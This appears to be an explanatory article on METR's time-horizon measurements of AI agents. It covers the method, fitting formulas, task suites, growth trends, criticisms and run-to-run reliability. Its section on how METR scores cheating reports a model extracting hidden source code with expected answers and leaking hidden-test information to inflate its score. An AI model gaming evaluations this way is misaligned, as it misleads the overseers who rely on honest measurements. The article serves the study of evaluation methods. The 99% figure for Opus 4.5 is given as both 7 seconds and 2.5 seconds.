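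METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the first suite, METR used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the tasks lasting a minute or more, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human timings.

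A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest person has more influence on it. METR leaves out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) disputes this choice in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

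Next, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness and fix avoidable failures. It then runs the agent on every task, about eight times each in the 2025 study and six times now, or roughly 1,000 runs per agent. It scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, to succeed the agent must reach a threshold that represents human performance, usually the target the people were given.

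Before using the results, METR reviews the runs for reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens to finish. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks so that the family does not dominate the result.

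METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR randomly resamples the task families, tasks and runs, fits the curve again, and repeats this 10,000 times. A wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks were selected.

### The formula and what it implies

The curve has this form:

P(success) = sigmoid(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is sigmoid(0), or 50%. The fitting program finds the *h* and *b* that best match the agent's successes and failures.

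Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^b. Going from 1 minute to 2 therefore has the same effect as going from 5 hours to 10. The larger *b* is, the more steeply the success rate falls around the horizon, and the narrower the range of lengths over which it falls.

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models, which supports using human time as a measure of difficulty. However, Fithian (2026) argues for a differently shaped curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

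The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The sigmoid function equals 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, which is about 1.386. So at the 80% horizon:

b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) = 1.386

log₂ t = log₂ h − 1.386 ÷ b

t = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

On its first suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.42 doublings, so *b* is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

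Once *h* and *b* are known, the formula gives the rest of the curve. METR published only the figures in the 80% and 50% rows below. The others are calculated from those two estimates.

| Chance of success | Human time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | just under 2 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 43% | 8 hours |
| 22% | 40 hours |

The 99% horizon of 2.5 seconds for Opus 4.5 in the first row mostly reflects the assumed shape of the curve. Taken literally, it means that the model is 99% reliable only on tasks about as short as picking out a file name. If the 50% horizon stayed at 289 minutes, doubling the 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 40 would raise the 99% horizon tenfold, from 2.5 seconds to 25.

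Faulty tasks would also matter much more at a 99% standard. The first suite had 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less. If one of them had a wrong answer key, a perfect agent would fail 1.5% of its runs on those tasks, which is more than the 1% allowed.

METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which had doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the 2025 study.

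The ratio between the two horizons can still vary between models. In that study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope between about 0.54 and 0.69. For Opus 4.5, it was almost eleven times shorter. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time would therefore have gained less from Opus 4.5 than its 50% horizon suggests.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and the model's chance of completing any one task of that length may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve uses only task length, so it cannot predict which of these groups a new task will be in.

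### The first two suites

The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, an earlier collection of varied software tasks lasting from 1 minute to 30 hours, and 7 came from RE-Bench, an earlier set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks. METR wrote the other 66, which are very short, so that it could also measure models released before 2023.

In January 2026, METR replaced this with a suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mainly because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some scoring programs contained errors. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the human times for the rest.

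METR also changed the software that runs its evaluations. To test the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. All of these changes were within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes most of the difference between the two suites' results to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

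The table shows METR's January 2026 comparison of the two suites, with models in order of release. Horizons are in minutes, followed by their 95% intervals.

| Model | First suite | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
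| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the suites, from about 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. Comparing two models therefore requires figures from the same suite. The larger suite made the estimates for the longest horizons more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times, though the interval is still very wide.

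### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

Kwa and colleagues looked for reasons by reading a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had not worked, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in half of its failures. The two sets of failures are not directly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks.

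METR summarises the growth as a doubling time, the number of days in which the best models' horizon doubles. The result depends on which years and which suite it uses:

| Models included | First suite | Second suite | Yearly growth, second suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

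The last column is calculated from the doubling times. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the second suite, so the top row combines those models' old estimates with newer models' results. The often-quoted "seven months" comes from the original 2025 estimate of the doubling time, which was 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240.

Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in forecasts. A one-hour horizon today would grow to under 4 hours in a year on the since-2019 trend, but to 17 hours on the since-2024 trend. The faster trend fits recent models better but covers a shorter period. METR published an interval of 107 to 161 days for the second suite's since-2023 doubling time, but none for the since-2024 figure.

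Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of suite. The new tasks lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised those of several recent models, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time also depends on the kind of task. Kwa and colleagues got around 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

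METR has more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for agents, every model's horizon will be too high, but the growth from one model to the next may still be about right.

### The March 2026 correction and the 16-hour ceiling

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve's values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures above for these models are somewhat too high. After the correction, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, down from about 14.5 in February.

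Even the corrected figure was very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. If an agent passed every task, the results alone would set no upper limit on *h*.

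The suite had too few long tasks to solve this problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The 16-hour ceiling METR announced in May was therefore a limit of the tasks, and agents could have kept improving without METR being able to measure how much.

By August 2026, METR had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. It has limited capacity and doesn't evaluate every model, so its chart is not a complete ranking.

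### The November 2026 update

METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are rapidly getting better at work that could speed up AI research, and that this ability is getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the suite now includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

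Measuring human times for tasks this long takes many hours of skilled work. If METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts failed, as they roughly did on the longer tasks in the first suite, it would need six attempts, or up to 240 hours of work. That one task would take almost a tenth of the human time used for the whole first suite. METR can estimate how long a task would take instead, but any errors in the estimates would also affect the horizon calculated from them.

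*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is two and a half times the old ceiling of 16 hours. The figure is best treated as approximate because METR's intervals for the strongest models have been wide.

According to the same account, the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 110 days (3.6 months). Faisal gives a doubling time of about four months for the original chart, which would mean the trend has sped up only slightly, but METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months. The new doubling time is much shorter than that, but longer than METR's January 2026 estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. Because the tasks have changed, the difference between 89 and 110 days is weak evidence of a slowdown.

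In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Models have since moved ahead of that trend. Starting from 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2027, about a year before the earliest projected date. This estimate uses second-hand figures and assumes that growth continues at the same rate.

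Models did worse on work that needs judgement and gives little quick feedback. In one exercise, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both exercises are relevant to automating AI research, which requires deciding what is worth testing and whether an argument is sound.

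Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, its highest rating was "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with METR's recent rating. In both accounts, models do much worse on these tasks than on long tasks with a checkable answer.

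Training may explain part of the gap, since reinforcement learning favours work that a program can score. In METR's earlier work, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messier", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

That earlier comparison was possible because every task had a human time and a pass mark. A grade such as "borderline above the bar" doesn't correspond to a length of human work, so a doubling time can't be calculated from a series of such grades. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

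## How far time-horizon figures can be trusted

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and even that range reflects only the uncertainty from the selection of tasks and runs. METR calculates it as if the human times were exact, the curve had the right shape and every run were scored correctly.

Some errors affect every model equally. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Other errors affect newer models more than older ones, and these can change the doubling time as well.

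### Errors in the human times

The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. At that speed, Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would correspond to a little over an hour of an expert's work. Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, responds to this and other criticisms in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026). He agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, but thinks measuring every task by the same conventions, as METR did, matters most.

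Leaving out failed human attempts makes horizons too short. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 hours and a third gives up after 6. METR records 2 hours, although the third attempt suggests that the task takes longer. Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He accepts that human times would rise if METR treated a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. ErnestScribbler, who published a reanalysis of METR's data on 29 November 2026, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

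METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the second suite and relied on an expert's estimate. Those tasks include 26 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, compares estimates with measured times on tasks that have both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three.

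Random errors in the human times inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because tasks whose times are too high are more likely to end up among the longest. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more random error to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. The method is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

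ErnestScribbler also calculated how uncertainty about how long humans take on tasks affects METR's main results. This uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the author has published it so that others can check it.

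Doubling times are more robust because the tasks cover a wide range of lengths, which Kwa puts at a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks but gradually drifted to double the correct values for the longest, that would add one false doubling to the 13 and change the doubling time by only about 8%.

The same error matters much more over a short period. On METR's second suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 2.4 doublings. If the human times were right at one hour but double what they should have been at five hours, the real rise was 1.4 doublings, and progress was about 40% slower than it appeared. Kwa credits this concern to his colleague Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 because most of its long tasks were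 never timed. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias without more data from METR. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change.

### Comparing agents with people's own success rates

METR's 50% standard ignores how often people succeed, and only about half of the human attempts at tasks of a minute or more in the first suite succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for a different measure, the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than METR's human participants. By this measure, GPT-5's horizon was about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon at the time. Horizons doubled every 1.9 months by the new measure, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's over the same period.

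If METR's human results followed the same kind of curve as the agents', people would succeed on only about 3% of month-long tasks of the kind METR uses. The argument is that requiring an agent to succeed on 50% of them before calling it "human-level" would then be unreasonable, because people would not meet that standard themselves.

The weakness of the measure is its sensitivity to the human data. It finds the point where two fitted curves cross:

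agent's log-odds of success = a − b × log t

people's log-odds of success = A − B × log t

log t at the crossing = (a − A) ÷ (b − B)

If the two slopes, *b* and *B*, are almost equal, the last line divides by a number close to zero, so a tiny change in either slope changes the result enormously. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, which the post's author warned against taking literally. The author then assumed that people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. With that one change, Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 35.9 minutes.

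METR has played down its human success rates because the participants did not have strong enough incentives to succeed. These data therefore cannot support a comparison between agents and people. A useful comparison would need people who are paid well enough to keep working on the hardest tasks.

### The shape of the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, *f*, that could bend:

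log-odds of success = the system's ability − β × f(log₂ t)

Here β is a constant shared by all the systems. The fitted curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task was therefore barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

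Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizons for some of these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. The flat stretch therefore makes some of the earlier progress look larger than it was, but has little effect on current figures.

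The study also partly supports METR's chart. Its estimates of each system's general ability, once rescaled, are almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's figures may track ability well even where the conversion into minutes is wrong. The researchers do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could bend again beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. Such a bend could affect the longer tasks that METR added in November 2026.

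For the strongest models, results on easy tasks can distort the horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve gives a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

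Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks used one slope for all models instead of a separate slope for each. METR chose the original curve partly because it is easy to understand, and Kwa agrees that a more flexible one would be better if there were enough tasks to fit it.

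Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones shorten the 80% horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. Moss thinks METR's method ignores this variation. However, METR fits its curve to results from both easy and hard tasks, so the variation should already make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. Moss's correction would reduce METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 from 27 minutes to about 3, while a 100% increase would raise it to 54. Anyone using an 80% horizon to decide what to delegate should allow for errors in either direction.

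### How METR scores cheating

An agent can also raise its time horizon by reward hacking, which METR (2026) calls cheating and defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

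METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon under three rules:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure can make the horizon too short, because the model may have cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have shown the model's limit. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

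METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two are also far beyond the range the suite can measure. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly by the long-term trend and by other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far above the best existing ones. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

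Some models cheat much more than others, so cheating can distort the trend in time horizons, which a constant error in human times would not do. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR also believes the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons even with the same tasks and scoring rule.

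### Which tasks are in the suite

Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained models on them. For most models, leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which involve making programs or models perform better, and Opus 4.6 may simply be good at that. Leaving out the public tasks and also correcting for errors in human times gives 5 hours 20 minutes, still within METR's published interval.

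Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. Many of the human completion times were rough estimates, and the models are now old, so the growth rates are more useful than the individual horizons.

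In some kinds of work, longer tasks are not much harder for AI, so a time horizon has little meaning. For instance, the length of a video hardly affected whether models could answer questions about it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found that the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could complete it. This surprised METR because price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and the jobs resemble the tasks in METR's own suite.

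Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness and found that, among tasks of the same length, each additional messy feature lowered the average success rate by about 8%. Agents improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, so messiness probably affects the length of the horizon more than its growth.

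Automatic scoring makes agents look better than human review does. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found none of the passing changes ready to merge. Newer models did better in METR's 2026 study with project maintainers. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8 minutes when METR used the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests.

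Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. These are good reasons to doubt that a 12-hour horizon means an agent can do 12 hours of someone's job, but they do not explain why newer models keep completing longer tasks from the same suite, or why horizons also grew quickly on other organisations' benchmarks.

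### Which conclusions survive

There is good evidence that coding agents can complete much longer well-defined software tasks than they could a year or two ago. Their time horizons have doubled roughly every three to seven months, depending on the period and the task suite. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would be only 3.3 doublings, so it would shift the date at which agents reach a given task length by about one to two years. Kwa still supports the long-run trend and considers it more important than any particular model's horizon.

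The exact hours in time-horizon estimates are not reliable, and neither are small differences between models. Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It is also unclear whether time horizons are growing exponentially or faster. Moss argues that METR's data fit several trajectories, and the choice between them greatly affects forecasts. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing one assumption about how quickly doublings speed up or slow down can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

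Horizons of months or years would be hard to interpret even if METR could measure them, because most projects that take people months involve working with others, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do that person's job with no help at all. METR cannot use its suite to tell which, because none of the tasks involve a conversation with a person.

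Time horizons are also a poor basis for claims about job automation. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon does not double the work a company can automate. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. Naam argues from AI companies' own records that the tasks agents reliably complete at work are far shorter than benchmark horizons suggest. Kwa says that to work out how much time an agent saves, researchers would need to measure how long people spend instructing it, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

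## Why success falls over repeated runs and successive stages

An agent with a 50% success rate can be unreliable in two ways. It may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, or it may make a mistake early in a project and base later work on it. Rerunning the task can solve the first problem if someone can recognise a good result, but rerunning only the last stage of a project does not fix a mistake made in an earlier stage.

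### Repeating the same task

Researchers describe repeated runs with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If an agent has a chance *p* of completing a task, and its runs are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. pass@k is the relevant figure when someone can check the results and keep a good one. pass^k matters more when every result is used without being checked, as with an agent that updates a company's price list each night.

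The table compares two hypothetical agents that both succeed in half of their runs. One has a 50% chance of completing each task. The other always completes a third of its tasks, never completes another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest.

| Outcome | Even chance on every task | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|
| A single run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of two runs succeeds (pass@2) | 75% | 58% |
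| At least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Both of two runs succeed (pass^2) | 25% | 42% |
| All eight runs succeed (pass^8) | 0.4% | 33.5% |

An agent with the same chance of success on every task will almost always succeed eventually if it is rerun, but no task is safe to leave unattended. If an agent instead fails the same third of tasks every time, a user can learn which tasks to delegate, and rerunning that third wastes money.

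According to METR, tasks near GPT-5's time horizon were close to a three-way split between those it always passed, those it always failed and those it sometimes passed. "Always" is an approximation, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would still pass all six of METR's runs 53% of the time. But the small number of runs does not explain the split, because a task with an even chance of success would give six identical results only 3% of the time.

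Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all of METR's tasks and models. If each model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model. In fact, 83% were.

A model's time horizon is shorter when it must succeed on every one of several runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. On average, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. A model with an ordinary horizon of one hour would therefore have a four-run horizon of about 25 minutes.

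If an agent passes four of six runs of a task, squaring 4/6 gives 44% for pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed. Estimates made this way are slightly too high on average. The usual method instead counts the pairs of runs in which both succeeded, here six of 15, which gives 40%. It cannot estimate pass^8 from six runs, so a claim about eight successes in a row requires at least eight runs per task or an extra assumption.

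### Measuring consistency directly

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times on each task and calculated:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The two invented agents would score 0 and about 0.67 if the scores were calculated from their true success rates.

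All 15 models were modestly consistent at best, and they failed on some runs at many of the tasks they could solve. They usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random choice of words that normally makes a model's output vary. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences in the computers running the models.

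Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than success rates did. This measure of reliability also covered rephrased instructions and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence. Neither benchmark tests programming. One consists of general research questions that require a web browser and files, and the other has only 26 tasks, which simulate customer service. Coding agents may behave differently, particularly when they can run tests during the task.

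Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a problem, so their runs differ more. The consistency formula may also explain part of this result, because it gives an agent that always fails a task the same score as one that always completes it. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

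### A constant rate of failure

Agents may succeed less often on long tasks simply because they have more chances to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) turns this idea into a formula.

Suppose a task consists of steps that would each take a person one minute. The agent has the same chance *q* of getting through each step, and a failure at any step ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is then:

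S(t) = q^t

Let *T* be the agent's 50% horizon in minutes. Since q^T = 1/2, *q* must be 2^(−1/T), and so:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts the 80% horizon:

2^(−t/T) = 0.8

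t = T × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32 × T

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A factor of 70 is just over six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability at a given task length almost four years after reaching 50%. If they double every four months, it would take about two years.

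Published horizons do not match the predicted ratio of 0.32 very well. The ratio was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios from 0.17 to 0.25 across models, and the later figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give 0.09, all below the prediction. Agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on very long ones than Ord's model predicts.

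Some of the mismatch may come from how METR fits its curve. If Opus 4.5's two horizons changed by the largest amounts in Barry's alternative fits, its ratio would be about 0.29. The rest could mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because most fatal mistakes, such as misreading the request, happen near the start.

It could also mean that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord himself raised. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each task, but over the whole set the agent's 50% horizon is about 73 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. This happens because most failures at short lengths are on the hard tasks, and nearly all successes at long lengths are on the easy ones.

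### Does the risk of failure change within a task?

By February 2026, Ord had abandoned the idea of a constant failure rate and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that time-horizon curves cannot show this. The same curve could come from risks that fall, stay constant or rise within each task whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is in almost all of METR's published results.

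If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. In METR's data, however, requiring two successes from a leading model typically had the same effect as making the task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task, since a falling risk would put the figure above two.

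The evidence that risk rises is weaker than the evidence that it does not clearly fall. Zhao's confidence intervals ruled out both a constant and a falling risk for all five leading models in METR's first suite. In the second suite, they did so for none of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The analysis also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues. If longer tasks have harder steps, the apparent risk would rise even if agents did not get worse as they worked. Zhao, who relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

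People's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than Ord's model predicts. METR's human participants succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, from which the model would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. The figures may also combine people of very different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

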